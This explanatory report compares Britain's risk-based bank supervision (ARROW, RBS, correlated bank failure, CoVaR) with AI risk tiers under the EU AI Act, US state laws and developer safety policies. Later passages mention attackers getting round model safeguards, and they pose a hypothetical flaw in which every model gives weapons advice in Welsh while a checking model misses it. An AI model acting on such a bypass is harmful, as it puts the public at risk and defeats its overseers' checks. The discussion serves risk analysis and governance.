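The United States inspected its banks more intensively than Canada did but fared no better in the crisis. The FSA concluded that supervisory style was not clearly correlated with success, and that it didn't need to adopt the American model. Four countries are a very small sample, though, and the FSA was defending its own staffing plans. Spain also did worse after the table was compiled. Many of its savings banks failed, and in 2012 it had to borrow from other eurozone countries to rescue them, which further weakens the case for intensive inspection.

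The FSA suggested other reasons for the better results. Spain made banks build up reserves in good years against losses in bad ones. Canada required insurance on any mortgage with a deposit of less than 20 per cent, and limited banks' leverage. Subprime loans made up an estimated 2.5 per cent of Canada's mortgage market, against about 20 per cent of new American mortgages at the peak in 2006. The Spanish and Canadian rules applied across the market and did not depend on a supervisor correctly identifying which bank was in trouble.

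Weak rules are also the best alternative explanation for what happened to RBS. The reviewers found no evidence that it had ever breached the minimum capital requirement. They estimated that under Basel III, the stricter international rules agreed after the crisis, its highest-quality capital at the end of 2007 would have been about 2 per cent of its risk-weighted assets. The new minimum is 4.5 per cent, and the largest banks need 9.5 per cent in normal times to avoid limits on paying dividends. They also estimated that in August 2008 RBS would have had between 18 and 32 per cent of the liquid assets that the new rules require. The FSA judged its own supervision less significant to RBS's failure than these gaps in the rules.

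Regulators elsewhere shared the blame for the capital rules, but the FSA could have tightened its liquidity rules on its own. It recognised in 2003 that they were deficient, but decided in April 2004 not to consult on changing them, partly because it gave priority to the new capital rules.

#### Australia's scores and responses

Australia's supervisor, the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), also scored firms by the probability and impact of failure, but tied the result more firmly to a response. It introduced two tools in October 2002, according to IOPS's *Australia 2012* (2012). PAIRS produced the two ratings, and SOARS converted them into one of four "stances" (normal, oversight, mandated improvement or restructure). A firm could end up in a stricter stance because it was more likely to fail or because its failure would do more damage.

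APRA wanted its staff to treat similar firms consistently and to match the strength of their response to the firms' scores. It could also set a different capital requirement for each bank. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Macroprudential Analysis and Policy in the Australian* (2012) describes this as routine, though APRA changed a bank's requirement only after a substantial internal review.

The FSA could also set capital requirements for individual banks, and its supervisors considered raising RBS's requirement because of its property lending. They chose the stress tests instead. A system like Australia's gives supervisors who mark a bank down less room to respond with only a letter. But the score must be bad enough to change the bank's supervisory stance, and the FSA's scores for RBS stayed in the middle of the range until it was too late. Such a system would have helped only if British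 supervisors had also scored RBS more harshly.

Australia's banks came through the crisis relatively well. The scoring system doesn't deserve much of the credit, since Canada's banks also did well under supervisors who refused to score impact at all. But Australia's record makes it hard to argue that scoring firms by risk leads to disaster. APRA kept the system for a decade and a half and thought it had served well. In October 2020 it began to phase in a replacement, which it said would, among other improvements, account more systematically for how outside conditions affect each firm.

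#### Looking at banks one at a time

The FSA had missed conditions outside the banks. Turner told MPs that its "most important failure" was not seeing the build-up of risk across the system. John Varley, the chief executive of Barclays, had no complaints about the FSA's supervision of his own bank like those about Northern Rock, but he called the failure to spot systemic risk "the big miss". In its 2009 review, the FSA attributed this partly to its focus on individual institutions and said supervisors across the world had shared the fault.

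That last point limits what the four-country comparison can prove. It is decent evidence that more examiners would not have been enough, and that light supervision did not guarantee failure. But it can't rule out that judging banks one at a time contributed to the failures, because supervisors in all four countries did that. There was no case of a regulator that had ARROW's scores, a good view of the whole system and the authority to act on it.

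Another reason to think the method did some harm is that ARROW multiplied impact by probability, so a disaster that supervisors thought very unlikely added almost nothing to a bank's score. If a bank had an impact of 100 and supervisors put the chance of a freeze in wholesale lending at 4 per cent, the freeze would add 4 points of risk. If they put the chance at one in a thousand, it would add 0.1. Before 2007 the FSA's board thought such a freeze so improbable that it never explicitly addressed the possibility. Most economists and central bankers would have agreed, and a regulator with no scoring system might have made the same mistake, but under ARROW the mistake also affected how many people supervised each bank.

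Black's 2012 article *Paradoxes and failures* examines risk-based regulation and three related techniques. Principles-based regulation sets broad aims instead of detailed rules, meta-regulation supervises a firm's own controls, and enrolment gets others to do part of the regulator's work. Supporters had praised all four as flexible and responsive. Black found that in practice they could be out of touch or indulgent, and that they concentrated on systems and processes auditors could check. This focus fits the FSA's treatment of RBS, where supervisors examined the investment bank's controls and paid much less attention to its assets.

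Black argued that regulators need to understand how an organisation's structure and habits of thought change a technique once people start using it. She did not conclude that they should go back to adversarial "command and control". *The rise, fall and fate of principles based regulation* points out that detailed rules had not done much better in the crisis either.

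## How AI models are ranked by risk

Lawmakers and companies define risk tiers in advance and place AI models or systems in whichever tier they fit. No regulator scores models one at a time, as the FSA scored banks. A use tier depends on what an AI system is for, such as sorting job applications. A capability tier depends on what the underlying model can do, or on a proxy such as the amount of computation used to train it. The EU's AI Act has both kinds. California and New York have put capability tiers into law, and the largest developers have their own in company policy.

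### Use tiers in the AI Act

The European Commission, which enforces part of the Act, describes four levels of risk. The top level covers nine banned practices, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and scraping the internet for faces to build a recognition database. The second, high risk, covers uses that could seriously harm people's health, safety or rights. It includes software that sorts CVs, marks exams, scores applicants for credit or examines visa applications, as well as AI safety components in products such as surgical robots. Before selling these systems, their makers will have to assess the risks, use good data, keep logs and documentation, and provide for human oversight.

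The next class has only disclosure duties. For example, people should know when they are talking to a chatbot, and deepfakes need labels. Everything else, including spam filters and AI in video games, is in a minimal-risk class with no duties. The Commission puts the vast majority of AI systems in this class.

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them and added the ninth ban. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists the current dates.

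| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Disclosure duties, and enforcement of the rules already in force |
| 2 December 2026 | The ninth ban, on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for listed uses, such as hiring and credit |
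| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as lifts and toys |

The duties for listed uses were due in August 2026, but lawmakers delayed them because the technical standards for companies and the national authorities that would enforce the duties were not ready. In December 2026, a company can therefore sell CV-sorting software in the EU without meeting any of the Act's high-risk duties. It may be able to continue for years, because a system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its maker significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

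A system's tier depends a good deal on what its maker says it is for. An AI component counts as a safety component if its purpose is to reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. The amending law lets the maker determine the purpose and clarifies that a component meant only for convenience or efficiency has no safety function. A company can also conclude that a system on the high-risk list poses no significant risk. It must document its reasons and register the system, but it doesn't need prior approval.

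The ninth ban works differently because it takes safeguards into account. An image generator built for other purposes still falls under the ban if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get the forbidden images from it and the maker has no reasonable protections against this. With adequate filters, the same generator is legal. In the high-risk class, by contrast, a system's purpose determines its tier, which then determines the safeguards it must have.

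### Capability tiers in law

General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have too many uses to sort by purpose, so the Act sorts them by capability. Mishcon de Reya's *Classification of General-Purpose AI Models as General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk* reproduces the relevant article, which puts a model in the top class if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplications.

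A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations per parameter per token. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the fragments of words that the model learns from. Take an invented model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data:

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵

This model is well over the EU threshold. Its developer would have known that before training began, because a run of this size takes a lot of planning. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or expecting to meet it.

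A developer can then contest the result. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that the developer must use the model's capabilities to show that it poses no systemic risk despite its training compute. The compute threshold is therefore a first filter, and it is becoming outdated. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably cross the threshold in the coming months and that the Commission had not committed to changing it.

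Developers of models in the top class have extra duties. The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) lists these as evaluating the model, assessing and reducing its risks, testing it against adversaries, reporting serious incidents and protecting it from theft. A voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, explains how to meet these duties. Developers who follow its safety chapter define their own risk tiers for particular dangers, such as help with biological weapons. A developer whose model is in the law's single top class may therefore sort that model again under its own policy.

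California and New York set their compute threshold ten times higher and add a revenue test. As signed in September 2025, California's SB 53 covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, from a single incident.

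New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December, after agreeing on changes that brought it close to California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. It also creates an office to oversee these developers within the Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks and insurers. The revenue test attaches duties to a company as well as to its models, and proposals for entity-based regulation would take this approach much further.

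### Systemic risk in the AI Act and in finance

The Act calls its top class of models "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". People who know the term "systemic risk" from banking are likely to misread it.

*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* quotes EU legislation, which defines systemic risk in finance as a risk of disruption in the financial system that could seriously harm the wider economy. The paper also gives a definition in which one event sets off a series of losses along a chain of institutions or markets. Under either definition, systemic risk depends mainly on how the parts of the financial system affect one another. Lehman Brothers posed a systemic risk because so many other firms had lent to it, traded with it or held similar assets.

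The AI Act's definition of systemic risk starts from the individual model. According to Springlex's *Article 52 Procedure*, an unofficial copy of part of the law, the risk must be specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models, have a significant effect on the EU market because of the model's reach or potential for harm, and be able to spread at scale. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

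If a frontier model could help a small group make a biological weapon, that is a systemic risk under the Act, even if no other model has the same flaw and the financial system is unaffected. Now suppose that thousands of hospitals rely on the same small model for scheduling, and it fails at all of them on one morning. A bank supervisor would recognise this as systemic. Under the Act it probably isn't, because the danger comes from how widely hospitals use the model and has little to do with advanced capabilities.

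The two meanings overlap. *Recital 110* in the Act's preamble (artificialintelligenceact.eu) includes major accidents and the disruption of critical sectors among its examples of systemic risk, and says the risk grows with a model's reach as well as its capabilities. The Commission can also consider impact when it designates a model below the compute threshold. But the paper on digital platforms argues that defining systemic risk by the capabilities of single models contradicts decades of research in finance. It argues for the approach of the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms and puts its heaviest duties on those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The number of users is also a crude measure, but it is closer to what bank supervisors meant by impact.

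### Capability tiers in company policy

Developers usually base their own risk tiers on tests of what a model can do. One case from Anthropic shows how a test result can lead to a safeguard.

In 2025 Anthropic's policy required the safeguards of a tier called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Before releasing Claude Opus 4 that May, the company asked volunteers to write plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25 per cent on average, and those who also had the model scored 63 per cent. Anthropic did not think this proved that the model had crossed the threshold, but the result was too close to rule that out, so the company applied ASL-3 as a precaution.

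The tier required two sets of safeguards. To limit misuse, Anthropic ran classifiers, separate programs that checked conversations as they happened and blocked dangerous help with weapons. To prevent theft, it tightened internal security, for example by limiting how fast data could leave the computers that stored the model. A thief would then need longer to copy the model, which would give the company more time to notice.

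OpenAI and Google DeepMind use similar methods with different names. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, tracks biological and chemical dangers, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. If a model reaches the "High" level in one of these, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. If it reaches "Critical", OpenAI must also have safeguards during development. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels" for several dangers, and the September 2025 version added harmful manipulation to them.

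These tiers measure danger more directly than a compute threshold does, but the companies that wrote them can change them. OpenAI's 2025 revision allowed it to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, separating the measures it would take on its own from those it thought the whole industry should adopt. Both changes reflect how little one company can do about competitors that take less care. They also mean that a tier's safeguards may depend partly on what other companies do.

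### One model in several tiers

Suppose the invented model's developer has annual revenue of $300 million, and other companies build products on the model. In the developer's own tests, the model gives little help with weapons.

| Scheme | What decides the tier | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, CV-sorting product | Purpose | High risk, with duties from December 2027 |
| AI Act, customer-service chatbot | Purpose | Disclosure duties |
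| AI Act, spam filter | Purpose | Minimal risk, no duties |
| AI Act, the model itself | 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations | Presumed systemic risk |
| California and New York | Under 10²⁶ operations | Outside the frontier rules |
| Developer's own policy | Weak results on weapons tests | Ordinary safeguards |

So the same model is in one of the EU's highest risk categories, is unregulated as a frontier model in California, and is considered unremarkable by its own developer. These results are consistent because each scheme measures something different. The CV-sorting product can treat applicants unfairly even if its model contains little information about weapons. But an official can learn very little from a "high risk" or "low risk" label without knowing which scheme it came from.

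The duties also fall on different companies. The developer is responsible for the model, while the company selling the CV-sorting product will be responsible for its effects on applicants. If a flaw in the model makes the product unfair, the seller may not be able to find or fix the flaw.

If someone found a way past the model's safeguards next month, the model would become more dangerous. None of the legal tiers in the table would change automatically, because the model's purposes and training compute would be the same.

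### Tiers based on expected harm

Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Tiers*, argue that tiers should reflect how much harm to expect. Their paper came out of an expert meeting that the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group, held to work towards a common standard. They recommend estimating the likelihood and severity of each harm, as the nuclear and aviation industries do. In their illustration, an 85 per cent chance of fairly minor harm might be acceptable and a 95 per cent chance unacceptable, while for serious harm a 1 per cent chance might be acceptable and a 5 per cent chance unacceptable.

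Most developers rely on capability tests because they are fairly simple to run, but the Oxford paper points out several limits. A model can be weak in most areas but strong in one that nobody tested. A test also gives only a lower bound on what a model can do, since users may later find better ways to draw out its abilities. And a test that shows a model can help with a weapon doesn't measure how many people want to build one, how skilled they are, or how likely they are to get past the safeguards. Governments often know more about this than developers do, so the paper suggests that public bodies supply some of the information.

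Cybersecurity seems the most promising area for numerical estimates. Existing records of attacks provide a baseline. AI will also probably break into weak systems before well-defended ones, so smaller harms should give some warning of larger ones. Loss of control, where an AI acts against its makers' intentions, is much harder to quantify because the possible outcomes vary widely. Where numerical estimates are impossible, the paper proposes defining tiers by detailed scenarios, and by capability alone only if scenarios fail too.

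The paper also proposes that developers classify a system repeatedly. They would forecast its tier before training, check that forecast during and after training, and reassess the system after release if it gained new abilities or the threats around it changed, for example because someone discovered a new way to evade safeguards. They would put borderline systems in the higher tier and allow a wider margin for error where measurement is poor or the potential harm is severe.

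#### Choosing the safeguards

Caputo and colleagues describe two ways to link a risk tier to safeguards. In the first, society sets a limit on risk and the developer chooses how to stay within it. If a safeguard costs $500,000 and cuts misuse by 10 per cent (the paper's invented figures), the developer can buy it or find something better. In the second, a regulator requires particular safeguards whatever they cost. Caputo and colleagues think the second way may be better while the science is immature, or if the regulator doesn't trust companies to weigh safety against cost.

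The first method resembles ARROW's "net" probability, in which good controls lowered a bank's score. This rewards better controls, but only if someone can tell how well they work. The paper points out that attackers can currently remove or get around safeguards, so an extremely capable model might belong in the unacceptable tier whatever safeguards its developer adds.

#### The problem with multiplying

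Expected harm is much like the FSA's formula of impact multiplied by probability, and it has the same weakness with very unlikely disasters. Suppose a developer thinks a model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of contributing to an attack that kills a million people. The expected toll is 10 deaths, the same as for a 1 in 10 chance of an accident that kills 100. The developer can use plenty of records to help estimate the chance of an ordinary accident, but hardly any for the attack. If the developer's estimate for the attack is too low by a factor of 100, the expected toll is 1,000 deaths.

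A margin for error helps only if people have some idea how wrong they might be. The FSA's board had no idea how wrong it might be about a freeze in wholesale lending. According to the Oxford paper, AI is likely to bring dangers that nobody has yet thought of, and a risk score calculated by multiplication can't include those either.

Adding up the risks from several developers is also difficult. The paper observes that most discussion concerns how individual companies manage risk, while society accepts the combined risk from all of them. Its illustrative example treats a 1 per cent chance of serious harm as acceptable and a 5 per cent chance as unacceptable. If six developers each release a model with a 1 per cent chance of causing such harm, and the chances are independent, the chance that at least one model does so is 5.9 per cent. Caputo and colleagues want common standards partly so that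 governments can calculate this combined risk.

### How far this resembles scoring banks

The comparison with bank scoring holds best for the officials enforcing the AI Act, who have limited time and use assessed risk to decide where to spend it. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Commission's model evaluation unit had 36 staff just before its powers began on 2 August. Three weeks later, the Commission's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) says that developers of models with systemic risk got additional questions.

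If a few dozen models cross the compute threshold, 36 people would be about one per model. The FSA had about six people supervising RBS alone, which was far too few. The amending law requires the Commission to give the AI Office enough permanent expert staff but sets no number.

The comparison is weaker for the tiers themselves. A high impact score got a bank more meetings with its supervisors, but it did not by itself oblige the bank to hold more capital or lend more carefully. Tiers in the AI Act carry fixed duties, so a developer above the compute threshold has to test its models and report serious incidents even if no regulator contacts it.

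A bank that the FSA scored too low received less attention from supervisors but still had to follow the same capital rules as its rivals. An AI model wrongly placed below a threshold, however, avoids all the extra duties. If lawmakers leave a dangerous use off the high-risk list, every product with that use avoids them too. In this respect, AI tiers are more like the risk weights in bank capital rules than the FSA's scores.

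Fixed duties also have an advantage over ARROW. Like Spain's reserves and Canada's limits on leverage, a duty to report incidents doesn't depend on a supervisor picking out the right firm, and an official can easily see whether a developer has filed a report. But the more important duties in the AI Act are open-ended, so someone has to judge whether each developer has assessed and reduced its risks well enough.

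The AI Office has strong powers to do so. It can demand documents, evaluate models and order changes. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, adds that the Commission can restrict a model's access to the market and fine its developer up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million. If the same corporate group makes both a model and a product built on it, officials can usually also enter the group's premises in the EU, copy its records and question its staff about the product. Finding time to use these powers will be harder. An office with 36 evaluators could easily neglect a developer's safety tests, as the FSA did with RBS's stress tests.

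## Correlated failure among banks that each looked sound

Ten banks can each have a low chance of failing and still be likely to fail together if any one of them fails. Correlated failure, in which several firms fail together, can come from common exposure or contagion. Banks have a common exposure when they have all lent against the same kind of property, borrow from the same lenders, or use similar models to decide when to sell. One event can then hurt them all, even if they have never dealt with one another. In contagion, one bank's failure brings down others that might otherwise have survived.

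Contagion can spread through unpaid debts. Suppose two banks, A and B, each have £100 million of assets and £5 million of capital. If B has lent A £6 million, and A fails and repays nothing, B is insolvent too.

Failure can also spread through prices. Suppose B has made no loans to A but owns £30 million of the same mortgage bonds, valued at market prices. A sells its bonds in a hurry and the price falls by 10 per cent. B loses £3 million, which leaves it with £97 million of assets and £2 million of capital, so its leverage rises from 20 times to almost 49. To get back to 20 times, B would have to sell £57 million of assets, and those sales would push prices down further. Economists call this forced selling a fire sale.

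Tobias Adrian of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and Markus Brunnermeier of Princeton University think that indirect effects like these do more damage than direct debts. In *CoVaR*, they also calculate how losses grow as they pass back and forth between two groups of firms. If each pound that either group loses costs the other 50p, an initial loss in one group grows by a third (1 ÷ (1 − 0.5 × 0.5) = 1.33). At 80p, it nearly triples.

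Common exposure and contagion often work together. Bank A's fire sale hurt Bank B only because both owned the same bonds. *A simulation of the insurance industry* raises the same concern about insurers, whose similar portfolios could make a sell-off much worse.

### Ten banks with the same scores

Suppose ten banks each have a 2 per cent chance of failing in any year, and their failures are independent. There are 252 ways to pick five banks out of ten, so the chance that exactly five fail is:

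252 × 0.02⁵ × 0.98⁵ = 7.3 × 10⁻⁷

Adding the much smaller chances of six or more failures gives 7.4 × 10⁻⁷, or about once in 1.3 million years.

Now add a shock, such as a freeze in wholesale lending, that has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year. When it happens, each bank fails with 90 per cent probability. To keep each bank's total risk at 2 per cent, lower its chance of failing in an ordinary year to 1.11 per cent:

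(0.01 × 0.9) + (0.99 × 0.0111) = 0.02

In a shock year, nine of the ten banks fail on average, and at least five almost certainly do. Five or more banks therefore fail together about once a century, more than 13,000 times as often as before.

| | Independent failures | Shared shock |
|---|---|---|
| Each bank's yearly chance of failing | 2% | 2% |
| Average number of failures per century | 20 | 20 |
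| Five or more failures in one year | Once in 1.3 million years | Once in 100 years |
| If one bank fails, chance that a given other bank fails that year | 2% | 41% |
| Chance of a year with no failures | 82% | 89% |

A supervisor who multiplied each bank's impact by its probability of failure would get the same ten scores in both columns.

The supervisor couldn't rely on experience either, because the more dangerous system has more years without failures. There is an 82 per cent chance that the shock doesn't occur in a given 20-year period. If it doesn't, the banks with the shared weakness will have about two failures in that time, compared with four for the independent banks, and will look like the safer group.

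No one can use the calculation to estimate how often real banking crises happen, because the result depends almost entirely on the assumed chance of the shock. If that chance were 1 in 1,000, five or more banks would fail together about once in 1,000 years. To estimate the danger, supervisors would have to know what the banks own and who funds them, and form a view about events that may not have happened in their working lives.

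### The regulator's dilemma

Supervisors usually want a bank to spread its risks. Paul Tucker, then a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said that most bank failures stem from large or concentrated exposures. But if every bank spreads its risks in the same way, they end up owning much the same assets. *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma* (Beale, Rand and colleagues, 2011) studies this problem.

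Beale and colleagues modeled several banks that divide their money among several types of asset, each of which can suffer random losses. A bank fails if its total loss exceeds what it can absorb, and the cost to society rises faster than the number of banks that fail at once. Each bank can make itself safer by diversifying, but when banks diversify in similar ways, the chance of several failing at once can go up. In the model, the expected cost to society depends largely on how much risk the banks are exposed to and how much their holdings differ. The researchers suggest that regulators encourage banks to diversify in different ways.

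A smaller invented example has two banks and two assets, mortgages and business loans. Each bank has capital worth 5 per cent of its assets. In any year, each asset has an 8 per cent chance of an ordinary slump, which cuts its value by 8 per cent, and a 2 per cent chance of a severe slump, which cuts it by 12 per cent. The two assets slump independently.

| What the banks hold | Each bank's chance of failing | Chance that both fail |
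|---|---|---|
| One has only mortgages, the other only business loans | 10% | 1% |
| Both have half of each | 4.6% | 4.6% |
| Both have 60% mortgages | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| One has 60% mortgages, the other 40% | 2.8% | 1% |

If two banks each hold a different asset, each fails in any slump in its own asset. If both instead split their holdings equally between the two assets, each survives an ordinary slump in one of them, because it loses only 4 per cent. Splitting holdings this way cuts each bank's risk of failure by more than half, but makes it nearly five times as likely that both fail together. Society is worse off if a double failure does more than five times the harm of a single one.

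A bank with 60 per cent in mortgages can survive a severe slump in business loans but fails in a severe mortgage slump. If one bank favours mortgages and the other favours business loans, a severe slump in one asset causes only one of them to fail. A supervisor who looked at each bank alone would give the same score to the banks in the last two rows, although the two banks are nearly three times as likely to fail together when both favour mortgages.

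The banks in this example can hold different assets without becoming less safe. In the model from Beale and colleagues, however, the mix of assets that is best for a bank may not be best for the system, and a bank has little reason to accept more risk for the sake of its rivals. Regulators would also struggle to decide which bank should own what. Even if they managed it, assets that seemed unrelated in good times might still fall together in a panic.

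Banks' reserves of liquid assets were a real example of this problem. Tucker (2009), in *Comments Occasioned by the Turner Review*, said that banks had too often filled these reserves with notes issued by other banks. One bank could expect to sell such notes if it needed cash, but the notes were no longer liquid when all the banks needed cash. Regulators had long ago stopped counting one bank's holdings of another's capital as capital, so that the banking system wouldn't appear to have more capital than it did. Tucker suggested that regulators could perhaps apply the same principle to liquidity.

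### Measuring one bank's part in a crisis

Banks commonly measure their own risk by value at risk (VaR), the loss they expect not to exceed in a given proportion of cases. If a bank's 99 per cent weekly VaR is 7 per cent, it should lose more than 7 per cent in only one week out of 100.

Adrian and Brunnermeier's measure, CoVaR, is the VaR of the whole financial system when a particular bank is in a particular state. To estimate how much worse things look when that bank is in distress, they subtract the system's VaR when the bank is having a median week:

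ΔCoVaR = CoVaR(system, given that the bank's loss equals its own 99% VaR) − CoVaR(system, given that the bank's loss is at its median)

They estimated this from the weekly share returns of 1,823 American financial firms between 1971 and 2013. If returns follow the normal distribution (the bell curve), the formula becomes very simple:

ΔCoVaR = 2.33 × σ × ρ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the system's returns, ρ is the correlation between the bank and the system, and 2.33 is the number of standard deviations that corresponds to 99 per cent. Suppose σ is 3 per cent. A bank with a correlation of 0.8 then has a ΔCoVaR of 5.6 percentage points, and one with a correlation of 0.2 has a ΔCoVaR of 1.4, even if the two banks have the same VaR.

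ΔCoVaR also captures the risk from small banks that behave alike, which Adrian and Brunnermeier call "systemic as a herd". If a £200 billion bank split into 50 identical banks of £4 billion, a regulator who scored impact by size would give each a fiftieth of the original score and might stop watching them closely. But each would have the same ΔCoVaR as the original bank, because when one is in distress the other 49 probably are too.

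#### Limits of CoVaR

CoVaR measures statistical association and doesn't separate contagion from common exposure. A high reading could mean that a bank's distress would cause losses at other banks, or only that it would suffer losses alongside them. Adrian and Brunnermeier warn regulators against using CoVaR as an explicit target or basing taxes on it.

The original CoVaR formula can also fall as a bank becomes more closely correlated with the system. *On dependence consistency of CoVaR and some other systemic risk measures* (Mainik and Schaanning, 2012) showed that with normally distributed returns, CoVaR rises with correlation only up to about 0.71, then falls until, at a correlation of 1, it is back to its value at zero. The formula fixes the bank's loss at exactly its VaR, and a system that follows the bank very closely is unlikely to do much worse than that. Subtracting the median case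 solves the problem when returns are normally distributed. But a bank in distress can lose far more than its VaR, so Mainik and Schaanning prefer to consider all losses at least that large. In the models they tested, this version rose consistently with the strength of the link between the bank and the system.

Other measures based on share returns can mislead supervisors too. Löffler and Raupach (2018), in *Pitfalls in the Use of Systemic Risk Measures*, found fairly ordinary cases in which a bank makes the system riskier while its measured contribution to systemic risk falls. A bank trying to improve its score could therefore make the system riskier.

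*How useful is market information for the identification of G-SIBs?* (Busch, Cappelletti and colleagues, 2021), a European Central Bank paper, compared ΔCoVaR with the official score regulators use to identify global systemically important banks. Across 73 large banks, the correlation between the two was only 0.3. The ΔCoVaR rankings also changed considerably with the period and the estimation method, and the paper concluded that they were unsuitable for policy. The official score may not be right either, since its weights come from judgement and have little evidence behind them, but a bank can at least see why its score went up.

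The results over a longer period are more encouraging. Acharya, Brunnermeier and Pierret (2024), in *Systemic Risk Measures*, tested ΔCoVaR and similar measures on American data from 1927 to 2023. Firms with high readings before a period of stress generally had more volatile shares and lower returns during it. The measures also helped to predict which banks would fail, although leverage at market prices was a better predictor than ΔCoVaR. That is only a mild criticism, because ΔCoVaR was never supposed to measure a bank's own chance of failure. (Brunnermeier helped to invent it, so he isn't a neutral judge.)

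Supervisors could not have used CoVaR to prevent the crisis, because the paper first came out on 5 September 2008, ten days before Lehman Brothers went bankrupt. Adrian and Brunnermeier later calculated that a forward-looking version of the measure, using data up to the end of 2006, would have predicted more than a third of the ΔCoVaR that followed. It relied partly on leverage, size and dependence on short-term funding, all of which supervisors could already see.

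### The belief that risk had been dispersed

Many economists and officials shared the industry's view that securitisation made banks safer. They expected a wave of defaults to cost many investors a little instead of ruining a few banks.

The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which monitors the world's financial system, took this view in its *Global Financial Stability Report, April 2006* (2006). The Financial Services Authority later reprinted a passage from the report as an example of the conventional wisdom. The passage said that spreading credit risk to a "broader and more diverse group of investors" had made the financial system more resilient, and cited "fewer bank failures" as possible evidence. But as the ten-bank calculation shows, banks that share a hidden weakness would usually have fewer failures too.

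The IMF's directors had discussed the report on 27 March 2006. According to the IMF's *Summing Up by the Chairman* (2006), they agreed that dispersing risk had made the system more stable, but they had doubts about the evidence. The new markets had grown in good times and had not yet been through a severe downturn. The directors also saw the lack of information about where the risks had gone as a major challenge for supervisors.

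They identified subprime mortgages as the main concern in the housing market. But they thought trouble in weaker parts of the financial system was unlikely to become systemic, and said regulators should rely more on markets to correct themselves. They had noticed the bad loans but didn't know how many banks would lose money on them.

Selling loans can spread the risk of each loan widely and still make the system more fragile if many of the buyers are highly leveraged banks that own similar bonds and depend on short-term funding, as many buyers were before 2007. This is the regulator's dilemma again, because each bank could reasonably say it had diversified.

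Other institutions were also fairly confident. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, judged in 2007 that financial systems were "well positioned" to cope with likely strains in the near term. It saw larger risks in the medium term, partly from property investments and heavy borrowing. Institutional Investor's *Financial Crisis Post Mortem* reported that in 2011 the IMF's own evaluation office blamed "groupthink" and poor governance for the IMF's failure to warn of the crisis.

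Despite its failings, the IMF had often warned that rapid credit growth was unsustainable, and rich countries in particular had often ignored the warnings, as the Financial Services Authority acknowledged. National directors also reviewed the IMF's reports before publication, which gave governments a chance to soften criticism. Better analysis might therefore have made little difference unless some authority had been willing to act on it.

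### Underlap

In Britain, the Bank of England and the Financial Services Authority (FSA) each had part of what was needed to deal with risks across the banking system. The Bank studied the financial system as a whole and published its findings in a regular *Financial Stability Review*, while the FSA supervised the banks and could tell them to change. According to the FSA, the Bank did some excellent analysis but concentrated on its inflation target, and its warnings led to no policy that would have offset the risks. The FSA concentrated on individual firms. Tucker called the resulting gap between the two institutions' responsibilities "underlap".

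The FSA's review concluded that the lack of a system-wide view contributed far more to the crisis than any specific failure in supervising individual firms. This conclusion suited the FSA because it shifted some blame from its supervisors to a failing it shared with the Bank. But Tucker worked for the Bank, and his account did not flatter it either. He told a conference on the review that banks could look adequately capitalised in isolation and still be vulnerable together because of their common exposures.

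Acting on a system-wide view would have been difficult even if one institution had been in charge. Tucker described a collective-action problem in credit booms. A bank may think that everyone is charging too little for risk, but if it stops lending while the others carry on, it loses business and may look foolish for years. He therefore thought the authorities had to restrain the banks together. He also doubted that anyone could write a reliable rule for when to do so, so officials would have to use judgement, probably while the banks were still reporting good profits.

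## Correlated failure among AI models

A risk tier can account for a flaw that many AI models share, provided someone tests for it. Suppose every frontier model gave dangerous advice about weapons when users asked in Welsh. A developer that tried Welsh prompts would find the flaw in its own model and could move that model to a higher tier. But it wouldn't learn that its rivals' models had the same flaw, or that the model it used to check the first one would miss it too. Testing models one at a time can't show that they share a flaw, just as scoring the ten banks separately couldn't show whether they shared a weakness.

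To find weaknesses that models share, someone would have to know what each model was trained on, who tested it and how many people rely on it.

### Two checkers

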